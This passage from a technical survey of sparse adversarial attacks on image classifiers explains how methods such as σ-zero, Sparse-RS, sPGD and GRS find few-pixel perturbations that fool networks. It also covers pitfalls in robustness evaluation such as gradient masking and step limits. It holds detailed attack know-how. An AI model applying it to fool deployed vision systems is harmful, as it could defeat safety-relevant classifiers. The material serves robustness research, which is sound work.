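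Decision boundaries are only locally flat, however, and a large change to a few pixels can move an image out of the flat region. On ImageNet, GreedyFool changes a median of 27 pixels, compared with 80.5 for SparseFool on the same network. Dong and colleagues attribute part of GreedyFool's advantage to updating every selected pixel in each round, whereas SparseFool assumes that the effects of pixels add up linearly.

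Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, kept the count itself but attached a price to it. Their attack minimises

$$f(x+\delta) + \lambda\|\delta\|_0$$

while limiting each change to ε, where f is now a classification loss and λ is the price of changing one more feature. (This λ has no connection with SparseFool's parameter.) If the price is high enough, changing nothing is best. A homotopy method starts there and lowers the price in stages, using the solution from each stage as the starting point for the next. The attack finds its initial price by raising λ until the first step of the optimiser changes nothing and then lowering it until something changes. It multiplies the result by a constant to enforce sparsity more strongly.

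Each step within a stage moves δ along the gradient and then decides which features are worth their price. Let s = δ − ∇f/L be the result of the gradient step, where 1/L is the step size. If s_i is within the permitted range, the attack keeps it only when

$$|s_i| > \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{L}},$$

and otherwise sets it to zero. The rule follows from a quadratic approximation of the loss. Setting feature i to zero raises the approximation by Ls_i²/2 and saves λ, so the change is worthwhile only if Ls_i²/2 exceeds λ. When s_i falls outside the permitted range, the attack moves it to the nearest permitted value and subtracts the square of the overshoot from s_i² before making the comparison. Because of the square root, λ has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the threshold.

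A small decrease in λ can add many changed features at once, so Zhu and colleagues cap the number of new ones at v per stage. If a stage begins with r changed features, the attack keeps at most the r + v largest changes. A perturbation of n features then needs at least n/v stages, each with its own run of the optimiser, so images that require more changes take longer to attack. In tests of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the homotopy attack took about 50 times as long as GreedyFool.

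Whether this extra time produces a sparser attack can depend on whether sparsity is counted in features or pixels. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues report that the homotopy attack changed an average of 387 features, compared with 1,128 for GreedyFool. GreedyFool selects whole pixels, so if it changed all three channels of each one, its 1,128 features belong to 376 pixels. The homotopy attack selects channels separately, so its 387 features may belong to between 129 and 387 pixels. Counted in pixels, it may have had no advantage. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the homotopy attack was sparser by either count. It changed an average of 2,706 features, and therefore at most 2,706 pixels, while GreedyFool changed an average of 10,837 features, or at least 3,612 pixels.

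### σ-zero

Carlini and Wagner had to search for a suitable c, and Zhu and colleagues had to control a falling λ. σ-zero needs neither. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, presented it at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It is an untargeted white-box attack that runs ordinary gradient descent on a smooth substitute for the l0 norm, with an added step that removes weak changes. For an image with d features, it minimises

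$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y) + \frac{1}{d}\,\hat\ell_0(\delta), \qquad \hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}.$$

The loss 𝓛 is the margin plus 1 while the network is still correct, and zero once it errs. The other part of the objective imitates the count of changed features. Each of its terms is zero for an unchanged feature and approaches 1 as the change grows, and a smaller σ makes the transition sharper. With the default of σ = 0.001, the formula gives the following values:

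| Size of the change | Contribution to the count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.47 | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The slope measures how strongly the penalty pulls a change towards zero. This pull is more than 200 times stronger for a change of 0.03 than for one of 0.3, so the penalty shrinks small changes and leaves large ones almost alone, as a sparse attack needs. An l1 penalty has the same slope at every size, so it also shrinks the large changes that contribute most to the attack.

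While the network classifies the input correctly, the gradient comes mainly from the margin loss, because the factor 1/d keeps the sparsity term small. Once the network misclassifies the input, the margin loss is constant at zero and only the sparsity term has a gradient, so the attack reduces the perturbation until the network is correct again. Because the attack alternates between the two terms in this way, it doesn't need to search for a weight to balance them.

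Gradient descent on a smooth formula tends to leave many changes close to zero but not exactly zero, and each of these would still count in the l0 norm. σ-zero removes them with a threshold τ that it adjusts as it goes. It starts with δ = 0, a step size η of 1 and a τ of 0.3. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to δ.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute component, which becomes 1 or −1.
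3. Subtract η times this normalised gradient from δ, and clip the result so that every feature stays between 0 and 1.
4. Set every component of δ smaller than τ in absolute value to zero.
5. Reduce η along a cosine curve.
6. If the network errs on the altered image, raise τ by 0.01η to make the perturbation sparser. Otherwise lower τ by the same amount, so that more features can take part.
7. If the network errs and δ has fewer nonzero components than the best solution so far, store δ as the new best.

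Normalising the gradient makes the step size independent of the network's scale, so networks with very large or very small gradients don't need their own settings. It also means that, in the first iteration, the feature with the largest gradient would move by 1 if its range allowed, and every other feature moves in proportion to its own gradient. Setting the threshold τ to 0.3 therefore removes every feature whose gradient is less than 30% of the largest.

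The attack stores its best solution separately, so it doesn't lose that solution if the current perturbation stops working when τ rises. After the final iteration, it returns the stored solution, or reports failure if it never found a perturbation that caused an error.

Computing the gradients takes almost all of the time, because the other steps are simple operations on each feature. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass counts as two forward-pass units here, so the default 1,000 iterations take 3,000 units. Cinà and colleagues report 2,000 queries for the same run because they count a backward pass as one query. Easy and hard images take the same amount of computation, because the attack keeps searching for smaller perturbations after its first success unless the evaluator adds a rule for stopping early.

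In the σ-zero experiments, the attack changed fewer features than its competitors, but its lead varied. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist dense attacks, it changed a median of 11 features, compared with 16 for the next best attack. On a network trained against l1 attacks, the medians were 32 and 34. Each feature is one colour channel of a pixel, so 11 features may belong to as few as 4 pixels. The minimum-norm attacks in the comparison date from 2018 to 2021 and ran with their default settings, so the results do not show how σ-zero compares with newer attacks or carefully tuned older ones.

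### When the attacker sees only the predicted label

All the attacks above use gradients, but SparseEvo (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) needs only the model's predicted label. An attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether a change has lowered the margin, so an attack that starts from the original image gets no guidance until the label changes. SparseEvo instead starts from an image that the model already labels differently, such as a photograph of another class, and uses its queries to replace that image's pixels with the original ones.

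SparseEvo keeps a population of mixtures, each of which takes some pixels from the starting image and the rest from the original. It combines mixtures, restores more of the original pixels and queries the model for a label. If the model still misclassifies the new mixture, it may replace a worse one in the population; otherwise the attack discards it. This gradual restoration makes the perturbation sparse, and the queries take up most of the running time.

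A plot of changed pixels against queries is the natural way to judge such an attack. The curve starts near the total number of pixels in the image and never rises, because the attack always keeps its best mixture. An attacker can stop at any point and still have an adversarial image.

A simple calculation suggests that the number of changed pixels falls steeply over the first queries and then flattens. At 224 × 224 pixels, restoring one pixel per query would take at least 50,076 queries to get from 50,176 changed pixels to 100. If each successful query instead restored 1% of the pixels that still differ, about 620 successes would be enough. Such large steps work less often as the redundant pixels run out. When half of the remaining changes are necessary, restoring five random pixels at once keeps the image misclassified only about 3% of the time. A small query limit should therefore mainly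 prevent the last reductions in pixel count.

### Signs that the search has failed

A success rate below 100% is the clearest sign of a poor search when an attack limits neither the number nor the size of its changes. Such an attack could in principle turn any image into one of another class, so its failures are not evidence that the network is robust. In the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, SparseFool succeeded on 56.4% of the images on the CIFAR-10 network where σ-zero's median was 11 features. The attack from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* succeeded on 14.7% from its default starting point and on 100% when it started from an image that the network already misclassified. σ-zero also reached 100%.

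Carlini and Wagner documented a similar mistake with defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks. It appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation had made the logits about 100 times larger, so the gradients of the class probabilities often rounded to zero, and the version of JSMA that used those gradients could not identify which pixels to change. A version that used the logits failed for another reason. JSMA adds up the effects on all the other classes equally, so it may reject a useful pixel because changing it also raises the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack succeeded on every image, and on MNIST it changed an average of 19 pixels for the distilled network, compared with 16 for an ordinary one.

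A successful attack can also change far too many pixels if it gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small adjustment makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues detect this by dividing the l1 norm of the perturbation by the number of changed features. If this average change is well below the limit ε, the attack is adding features to the count while barely changing them. Their attack then temporarily lowers the cap on new features and runs gradient descent on the existing ones, with almost all the weight on causing the error. For other attacks, an evaluator can repeat the search from several starting points. If the pixel count for the same image varies widely between runs, most runs have stopped short of the minimum.

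Redundant pixels are easier to detect. The evaluator restores each changed pixel in turn and checks whether the network still misclassifies the image. If it does, that pixel was unnecessary and the reported count was too high. Each check takes one forward pass, so a perturbation of 100 pixels adds 100 units to the 3,000 of a σ-zero run. The test can miss groups of pixels that are redundant only together, and it cannot find a smaller set elsewhere in the image. It is most useful for attacks that only add pixels, such as JSMA.

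When an attack is sensitive to its sparsity weight, a small change to a setting produces a very different pixel count. Zhu and colleagues tested their own attack without its cap on new features and its extra push out of local minima. In targeted attacks, the average number of changed features rose from 168 to 223 on CIFAR-10 and from 2,889 to 16,343 on ImageNet. Searching for a single best λ instead of lowering it in stages gave 283 and 13,582. Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack on MNIST rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values produced larger perturbations. Rerunning an attack to find a good weight multiplies its running time by the number of runs. Using one fixed weight for all images avoids the search, but the reported pixel counts may then reflect the setting more than the network.

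## Attacks that search within a fixed number of pixels

A fixed-budget attack has an easier task than a minimum-count attack because it doesn't need to find out which changes are necessary. It can change k pixels from the start, move each one to the end of its colour range, and stop as soon as the model makes an error. If k is 20 and ten well-chosen pixels are enough to fool the model, the other ten changes can be unnecessary. Croce and colleagues always use the whole budget because they expect a larger perturbation to cause an error sooner.

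This freedom can make a large difference. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks at k = 20 on nine public CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks. Robust accuracy was 18.8% to 37.1% under σ-zero and 3.1% to 11.8% under the best fixed-budget attack for each network. Some of this gap arises because σ-zero minimises the number of features changed, while the test counts pixels. On two ImageNet networks at k = 50, σ-zero did about as well as the best fixed-budget attack.

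Success at k = 20 doesn't show whether 12 pixels would have been enough. To find the smallest budget that works for an image, an evaluator has to rerun the attack at several budgets. If 64 pixels are known to be enough, a binary search takes six more runs, and each failed run uses its full step limit.

### PGD0 and the problem of projection

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein adapted PGD to pixel budgets in 2019. Their attack, PGD0, first takes an ordinary dense gradient step, which changes every pixel. It then keeps the k pixels with the largest changes and restores all the others:

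$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_k(\delta + \alpha g).$$

Here g is the rescaled gradient of the loss, α is the step size, and Π_k keeps the k largest pixel changes within the valid colour range.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) reports that PGD0 is very likely to get trapped in a local maximum of the loss. One plausible reason is the projection, which resets every pixel outside the support to zero change after each step. If every pixel in the support has changed by at least 0.8, and a single step can move a pixel by at most 0.1, no outside pixel can enter the support. Larger steps let new pixels in, but the attack then relies on the gradient, which poorly predicts the effect of a large change.

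On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, PGD0 left a robust accuracy of 15.1% to 29.5%. It was stronger than σ-zero on most of them, but much weaker than the best fixed-budget attacks.

### Sparse-RS and random swaps

Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, is a random search that doesn't use gradients. It starts with k random pixels and gives each one a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1. Each iteration makes a random swap as described earlier, but may exchange several pixels at once. The new pixels get random extreme colours, and the attack keeps the swap only if the loss falls.

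For an untargeted attack, the loss is usually the margin. Using only extreme colours makes each change as large as possible. A pixel keeps its colour while it stays in the support, so a pixel with the wrong colour must leave and re-enter later to change it.

The number of swapped pixels shrinks as the search goes on. It is a fraction of k, which falls from half of a chosen starting value to a twentieth of it. With k = 20, a starting value of 0.8 and 10,000 queries, the schedule is as follows:

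| Queries | Pixels swapped at a time |
|---|---|
| First 50 | 8 |
| 50 to 200 | 4 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 |
| 4,000 to 10,000 | 1 |

Large swaps can improve a poor support quickly, but they do more damage to a good one. If nine of the 20 pixels are helpful, restoring one random pixel leaves all nine in place 55% of the time, while restoring eight random pixels does so about 0.13% of the time.

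On the same ImageNet network, Sparse-RS reached an error of 98.2% with 50 pixels and PGD0 reached 87.0%, even though PGD0 could use the gradient. Their budgets were of the same order of magnitude, with 10,000 units for Sparse-RS and 6,000 units for PGD0, which ran for 2,000 iterations.

### Separating the pixels from their colours

Two gradient attacks split the perturbation into a mask m, which determines where the image changes, and a tensor p, which holds the size and direction of each change:

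$$\delta = m \odot p,$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The attack can then update the two parts in different ways.

*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) updates both parts with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method for optimising within a convex region. The attack lets each mask entry take any value from 0 to 1, limits the sum of the entries to k, and limits each change in p to ε. In every iteration, it treats the loss as linear and finds the best permitted mask and changes under that approximation. The best mask has a 1 at the k entries with the most favourable gradients and a 0 elsewhere. The best changes all have size ε and follow the sign of the gradient. The attack then moves m and p part of the way towards these. The step in iteration t is at most 1/√(t+1), and the attack halves it until the objective improves.

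SAIF needs no projection, because a weighted average of two permitted masks is also permitted. This works only because mask entries can be fractions and k limits their sum rather than the number of features changed. With k = 2, averaging a mask that selects features A and B with one that selects C and D gives four entries of 0.5, which still sum to 2 but change four features. An evaluator therefore has to count the changes in the final image. SAIF's k also refers to colour channels rather than pixels.

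Imtiaz and colleagues ran SAIF for at most 100 iterations and found that it usually converged in about 20. In targeted attacks on one ImageNet network with a limit of 100 features, it succeeded on 56% of images, compared with 0.4% for GreedyFool and none for the homotopy attack. It did much worse in Zhong and Liu's untargeted tests on eight CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks. With a budget of 20 pixels, SAIF left a robust accuracy of 38.5% to 59.6%, compared with 17.2% to 31.8% for PGD0. SAIF is also designed to keep each change small, which is no advantage under a pixel budget, but the result still makes it a poor choice for measuring robustness to such a budget.

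The attack that Zhong and Liu introduced, Sparse-PGD (sPGD), keeps the mask strictly binary. It gives each pixel i a continuous score s_i and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and let σ be the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One iteration has three steps:

1. Move the colours in p by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them to the valid range.
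2. Move the scores along their own gradient, rescaled to length β.
3. Set the mask to 1 for the k highest scores and to 0 for all other pixels.

The second step needs an approximation because a small change in a score usually doesn't change which k pixels score highest. sPGD leaves the selection step out of the derivative and uses σ′(s_i)⟨g_i, p_i⟩ as the gradient for pixel i. The inner product is the linear prediction of how much the change p_i would raise the loss, so sPGD chooses pixels using linear predictions, which are least reliable for large changes.

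There are two variants. The projected variant updates only the colours of the k selected pixels. The unprojected variant updates the colours of all pixels, including those that currently have no effect on the image, so a pixel that is selected later already has a colour shaped by the gradient. Zhong and Liu describe the projected variant as better at refining a solution and the unprojected one as better at exploring.

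The scores can keep changing without altering the mask, which leaves the attack stuck on the same pixels. If the mask stays the same for three consecutive iterations and the model still classifies the image correctly, sPGD draws new random scores but keeps the colours. With the usual step size α = 0.25, a colour channel can cross its whole range in four iterations.

sPGD costs three units per iteration. On the eight networks that defeated SAIF, its projected variant left a robust accuracy of only 6.3% to 15.8%. But it never checks whether a step has helped. It moves to each new perturbation even if the loss has got worse.

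### Running several attacks in sequence

No single one of these attacks was the best on every network. The tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* include three networks that each favour a different one:

| Network and budget | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard training, k = 50 | **3.7%** | 21.9% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 attacks, k = 20 | 9.3% | **8.5%** | 13.3% |
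| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity attacks, k = 20 | 9.4% | 15.7% | **7.2%** |

The figures are robust accuracies, so the lowest in each row marks the strongest attack.

Zhong and Liu combined the three into Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), modelled on AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness to dense perturbations. sAA runs unprojected sPGD first, then projected sPGD, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Once one attack causes an error on an image, the later attacks skip that image.

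Each of the two sPGD runs can take 30,000 forward passes and Sparse-RS can take 10,000, so an image that survives all three runs takes 70,000. An image that the first run breaks after 100 iterations takes 300. The total therefore depends heavily on the network. If 5% of the test images survive, they add an average of 3,500 forward passes per test image, but if 60% survive, they add 42,000.

### GRS: choosing swaps with the gradient

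sPGD follows the gradient even where it is misleading, and Sparse-RS ignores it even where it is helpful. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces, uses the gradient to choose its swaps but keeps a swap only if the margin falls. The paper is a recent preprint, and the results below come from its own experiments.

GRS starts, like Sparse-RS, with k random pixels. Let x_ic be the original value of pixel i in channel c, g_ic the gradient there, and v_j the current change to pixel j. One step works as follows:

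1. Give every pixel outside the support an add score, the fall in the loss that the gradient predicts if the pixel takes its best extreme colour:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c \max\big(-g_{ic}(1-x_{ic}),\ g_{ic}x_{ic}\big).$$

2. Give every pixel in the support a drop score, κ_j = −⟨g_j, v_j⟩, which estimates how much the pixel currently contributes to the attack.
3. Draw q pixels to add, favouring high add scores, and q pixels to drop, favouring low drop scores. As in Sparse-RS, q shrinks during the search.
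4. Restore the dropped pixels. In each new pixel, set a channel to 1 if its gradient is negative and to 0 otherwise.
5. Run the model forward and backward on the new image. If the margin has fallen, keep the image and its gradient. Otherwise, return to the old ones.

Suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the gradient (−1, 0.4, 0.5). Raising red to 1 should lower the loss by 0.8, and setting green and blue to 0 should lower it by 0.2 and 0.45. The add score is the sum of these, 1.45, and the pixel would become pure red.

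While the margin is at least 0.5, GRS computes the gradient in these formulas from the cross-entropy, a standard training loss, with its sign reversed so that a lower value favours the attacker. Once the margin falls below 0.5, GRS uses the gradient of the margin instead. The decision in the last step always depends on the margin.

Five rules determine the details of the search, and the most important is to accept a swap only if it lowers the true margin. In the earlier test, when GRS accepted every swap, robust accuracy on the standard ImageNet network rose from 3.3% to 27.3%. No other change tested had nearly as large an effect.

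GRS follows the ranking only loosely when it adds pixels. It converts each score into z, the number of standard deviations above the average, and draws pixels with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T). At a very high temperature T, all pixels are equally likely, as in Sparse-RS, while at a T close to zero, GRS always selects the top pixel. It uses T = 4 when adding pixels.

A high temperature limits the damage when the ranking is wrong. Let μ be the average z among the swaps that would improve the attack. If the scores follow a bell curve, the preprint's Proposition 3 implies

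$$\frac{P(\text{improvement with the ranking})}{P(\text{improvement with random choice})} \ge \exp\left(\frac{\mu}{T} - \frac{1}{2T^2}\right).$$

For a single choice, such as the pixel to add, the formula gives these minimum ratios:

| Temperature | Good swaps rank high (μ = 1) | Good swaps rank low (μ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 4 | 1.24 | 0.75 |
| T = 1 | 1.65 | 0.22 |

At T = 4, the guaranteed gain from a good ranking is smaller, but a bad ranking loses at most a quarter of the improvements.

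Real scores often have a few extreme values, which makes low temperatures riskier than the table suggests. At T = 4, a pixel ten standard deviations above the average is about 12 times as likely to be drawn as an average pixel, and at T = 1 it is about 22,000 times as likely. On three ImageNet networks trained against attacks, a temperature of 2 or less left GRS effectively choosing among one to three of the 50,126 pixels outside the support. Robust accuracy on two of these networks was 13.0% and 11.0% with T = 1 for adding, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% with T = 4.

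GRS uses T = 1 to choose which pixels to drop, because the drop scores are often more reliable and there are only k pixels to choose from. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, dropping a pixel chosen at T = 1 lost 35% to 37% less margin than dropping one at random. At T = 4, it lost only 13% to 14% less.

GRS sets a pixel's colour once, when it adds the pixel to the set it perturbs. Choosing the colour by the sign of the gradient gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. In an earlier version of GRS, replacing these colours with random ones raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Using a quarter of the steps to adjust colours further brought no significant benefit.

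The remaining rule prevents GRS from repeatedly testing the same few pixels. The gradient stays the same until the search accepts a swap, so the same pixels would otherwise keep ranking highest. GRS therefore adds every pixel it proposes to a list of excluded pixels, called a tabu list. It clears the list after a successful swap or when too few pixels remain. Without this list, robust accuracy rose by 4.0 points on one CIFAR-10 network and by 1.1 to 2.0 points on three ImageNet networks, but by at most 0.4 points elsewhere.

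### How GRS compares with sAA

The main comparison covers 18 settings. Thirteen use CIFAR-10, with budgets of 5 and 10 pixels for a standard network and 20 pixels for eleven networks trained to resist attacks. The other five use ImageNet networks with a budget of 50 pixels. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps or queries on 1,000 or 2,000 test images that were not used to tune GRS.

On 17 of the 18 settings, GRS was within one percentage point of sAA or stronger. It was significantly stronger on eight and significantly weaker on one, and on the other nine the difference was too small to be significant. GRS costs at most 30,000 forward-pass units per image, compared with up to 70,000 for sAA, and it was also several times faster in seconds on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the largest differences in both directions, including one from a further test with 100 pixels:

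| Network and budget | sAA | GRS | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity attacks, k = 20 | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 attacks, k = 20 | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against l-infinity attacks, k = 50 | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet, standard training, k = 100 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

sAA clearly beat GRS in only one main setting, the CIFAR-10 network trained against l2 attacks. It broke 50 images that GRS missed, while GRS broke 15 that sAA missed. Both sPGD variants did well on this network, and unprojected sPGD alone left 5.8% of images unbroken, so the gradient was already a good guide. On the standard ImageNet network, sAA was significantly stronger than GRS with 100 pixels. With 50 pixels, it was significantly stronger than one of three GRS runs with different random seeds.

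The last column shows that the two attacks still fail on different images. On the ImageNet transformer, combining their results lowered robust accuracy by three points compared with GRS alone. An evaluator who has time to run both gets a tighter upper bound on the network's true robustness, even where GRS is the stronger attack.

Three of GRS's settings came from a comparison of nine variants on two ImageNet networks, which could have favoured those networks. But the gain was similar on the test images, and was 0.9 to 1.6 points on the three ImageNet networks outside that comparison. On CIFAR-10, the final GRS ran with only one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point there mean little.

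GRS also needs gradients, which an evaluator may be unable to compute even with full access to the model. Croce and colleagues tested two classifiers of handwritten digits that run 50 steps of gradient descent, repeated 1,000 times, to make each prediction. Differentiating through all these steps would have taken too much computation. With a budget of 12 pixels, Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, raised the error on 100 test images to 55% for one classifier and 51% for the other. An earlier gradient-free attack had reached 31% and 23%, which made both classifiers look much more robust than they were.

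### How to recognise a misleading gradient

Zhong and Liu used sPGD to train networks as well as to attack them. One of these networks, sTRADES, learned from examples that sPGD had altered, under a training method called TRADES that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports these results for it at k = 20:

| Attack | Forward-pass units per image, at most | Robust accuracy |
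|---|---|---|
| sPGD, projected | 30,000 | 84.0% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 30,000 | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 10,000 | 61.4% |
| GRS | 30,000 | 58.0% |

Sparse-RS used less information and a third of the computation, yet it broke far more images than either sPGD run. This is the typical sign of gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't lead an attack to the errors that exist. An evaluator who used only sPGD would again overstate the network's robustness, since sAA and GRS together leave only 56.3%.

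Zhong and Liu attribute gradient masking in sparse attacks to the pixel budget, which isn't convex, so projection often pushes an update far from the direction of the gradient. The GRS experiments suggest that accepting every step is a bigger cause in sPGD. When GRS accepted every swap, the robust accuracy of sTRADES rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, making GRS a weaker attack than either version of sPGD. Projection can't explain this, because GRS swaps whole pixels and never projects.

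The gradient was also misleading on this network. Its predictions for adding a pixel and the drop scores both correlated negatively with the true effects, and the colours chosen using the gradient were best no more often than random colours. GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, and the preprint does not establish why. GRS's gradient-based choices do seem to help, since replacing them with random ones weakened an earlier version of the attack on sTRADES.

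A small lead for Sparse-RS is not evidence that the gradient is misleading. Sparse-RS beat the better sPGD run by 0.8 to 2.9 points on four CIFAR-10 networks trained against l-infinity attacks, but all four are among the nine networks on which gradient-based swaps succeeded more than twice as often as random ones.

Comparing these success rates early in a search may reveal a misleading gradient without two full runs. The preprint measured them just before step 100 on 17 networks. Gradient-based swaps succeeded less often than random ones on only two, sTRADES and another network trained against sPGD, where they succeeded 0.6 times as often. Later measurements are harder to interpret because, just before step 1,000, gradient-based swaps were also succeeding less often than random ones on three ImageNet networks where projected sPGD and Sparse-RS ended within about a point of each other.

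The risk is greatest when an evaluator tests a network with the same attack used to train it. Zhong and Liu also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD0's adversarial examples. With a budget of 20 pixels, its robust accuracy was 56.0% against PGD0 but only 2.9% against Sparse-RS.

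## Setting the step limit when some inputs are harder than others

A sparse attack may fool a model on one image within a few dozen steps and still fail on the next after 10,000. Many attacks stop working on an image at the first success, so their total running time depends on how vulnerable the images are and on how long the attack keeps trying. Let M be the step limit, u the number of images that the attack never breaks, and s_i the number of steps it takes to break image i. Then

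$$\text{total steps} = \sum_{i\ \text{broken}} s_i + M u.$$

Suppose an attack breaks 900 of 1,000 images after an average of 200 steps, and the other 100 withstand all 10,000 steps. The broken images take 900 × 200 = 180,000 steps, and the survivors take 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000. The survivors are a tenth of the images but use about 85% of the steps. Breaking the 900 images in half as many steps would save 90,000 steps, while halving the limit would save 500,000, provided that the 900 still break in time.

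Results from Cinà and colleagues show the same pattern on real networks. They ran Sparse-RS with a limit of 2,000 queries, let it change up to 24 features on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet, and recorded the average number of queries per test image. Multiplying the share of images the attack failed to break by 2,000 gives the part of this average that comes from those images.

| Network | Unbroken images | Mean queries per image | Of these, on unbroken images | On all others |
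|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity attacks | 27.5% | 770 | 550 | 220 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l1 attacks | 69.1% | 1,470 | 1,380 | 90 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 10.7% | 390 | 210 | 180 |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against l-infinity attacks | 54.1% | 1,170 | 1,080 | 90 |

Sparse-RS needed about twice as many queries on the CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 attacks as on the other CIFAR-10 network, and three times as many on the ImageNet transformer as on the standard network. In both cases, the images that survived the attack account for the whole increase.

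### Why averages of the same run disagree

In the example with 1,000 images, the attack takes an average of 1,180 steps over all images but only 200 over the images it breaks. If the limit rises to 20,000 and no further image breaks, the average over all images becomes 2,180, while the success-only average stays at 200. The median over all images doesn't change either. Raising the limit adds steps only to the surviving images, which affects the median only if they make up at least half of the test set. In that case the median is the step limit.

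The mean and the median can also differ widely when the attack succeeds on every image. In the ImageNet test by Croce and colleagues, Sparse-RS changed up to 150 pixels per image and needed a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. The faster half of the images took at most 25 queries each, so the slower half averaged at least 317. Predicting the total number of queries for a test set therefore requires the mean, since the median only describes a typical image.

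A success-only average can make a better attack look slower. Suppose a second attack breaks the same 900 images just as quickly, and then breaks 50 more after 5,000 steps each. Its success-only average is about 453 steps, compared with 200 for the first attack, but it takes 930,000 steps in total instead of 1,180,000 because fewer images run to the limit.

In *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (2020), Césaire, Schott and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on 6,000 ImageNet images. Raising the budget from 90 to 100 pixels increased the success rate from 99.62% to 100%, but it also increased the average number of model evaluations from 341 to 358, even though a larger budget should make every image easier to attack. The average may have risen because of which images it included. If it covers only successes, the 23 or so images that withstood 90 pixels were counted only at 100 pixels, and they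 probably needed many evaluations.

### How batches hide early stopping

Graphics processors work on many images at once, so an attack usually takes each step for a whole batch. If the code keeps finished images in the batch, the model keeps evaluating them until the slowest image finishes. When one image in ten survives, a batch of 32 has a 97% chance of containing at least one survivor, so nearly every batch runs for 10,000 steps. In the example above, the model would evaluate close to 10 million images instead of 1.18 million.

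Removing finished images from the batch avoids these evaluations but may save less time than expected, because a processor with room for 500 images can take almost as long to run one step on 50 as on 500. Replacing the finished images with new ones keeps the processor busy.

Running time can therefore fail to reflect savings in steps. Zhong and Liu timed their attacks on sTRADES, a network trained to resist sPGD, using 1,000 images in batches of 500. sAA, which skips any image that one of its attacks has already broken, took 148 minutes, while its three attacks run separately took a total of 146 minutes. Few images break early on this network, so skipping them saved few steps and did not shorten the run. To measure how much computation an attack uses, an evaluator needs to record the step at which each image breaks as well as the running time of each batch.

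### What a harder input costs

The additive model of random swaps from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows how quickly the number of steps grows with difficulty. The search collects helpful pixels one at a time until it has enough, and harder images need more. The paper gives the expected number of steps only for an image that needs ten helpful pixels, with N = 1,024 pixels in the image, a budget of k = 20 and γ = 50 helpful pixels to find. The other rows below apply the same formula to images that need 5, 15 and 20.

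| Helpful pixels needed | Expected steps | Steps for the last of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 117 | 27 |
| 10 | 300 | 45 |
| 15 | 644 | 93 |
| 20 | 2,071 | 648 |

An image that needs 20 helpful pixels takes almost 18 times as long to break as one that needs five. The twentieth pixel takes about as many steps as the first fifteen together, because by then only one pixel in the support can be restored without loss. An attack with a budget of 20 pixels cannot break an image that needs 21, so it runs until it reaches the step limit. If the limit is 10,000, that is as many steps as it takes to break 85 images that need five.

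An image can also be harder to attack because it has fewer helpful pixels. If the attack needs 20 helpful pixels and exactly 20 exist, it takes about 32,000 steps on average. An attack limited to 10,000 steps would usually fail, even though the image is vulnerable.

The number of steps needed also varies by chance between runs. For an image that needs 20 of 50 helpful pixels, the standard deviation is about 790 steps. A limit of 2,000 steps would stop a little under half of the runs on this image before they succeed, so it could count as broken with one random seed and as robust with another.

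A low step limit can make a network look robust when the attack only needs more time. Suppose every image needs ten helpful pixels on one network and 20 on another. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the attack would break virtually every image on the first network and leave well over 90% unbroken on the second. With 10,000 steps, it would break nearly every image on both. The apparent difference in robustness is then only a difference in search time. A longer search protects a model only if something, such as a query limit, stops the attacker from continuing.

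### From iteration counts to a robustness curve

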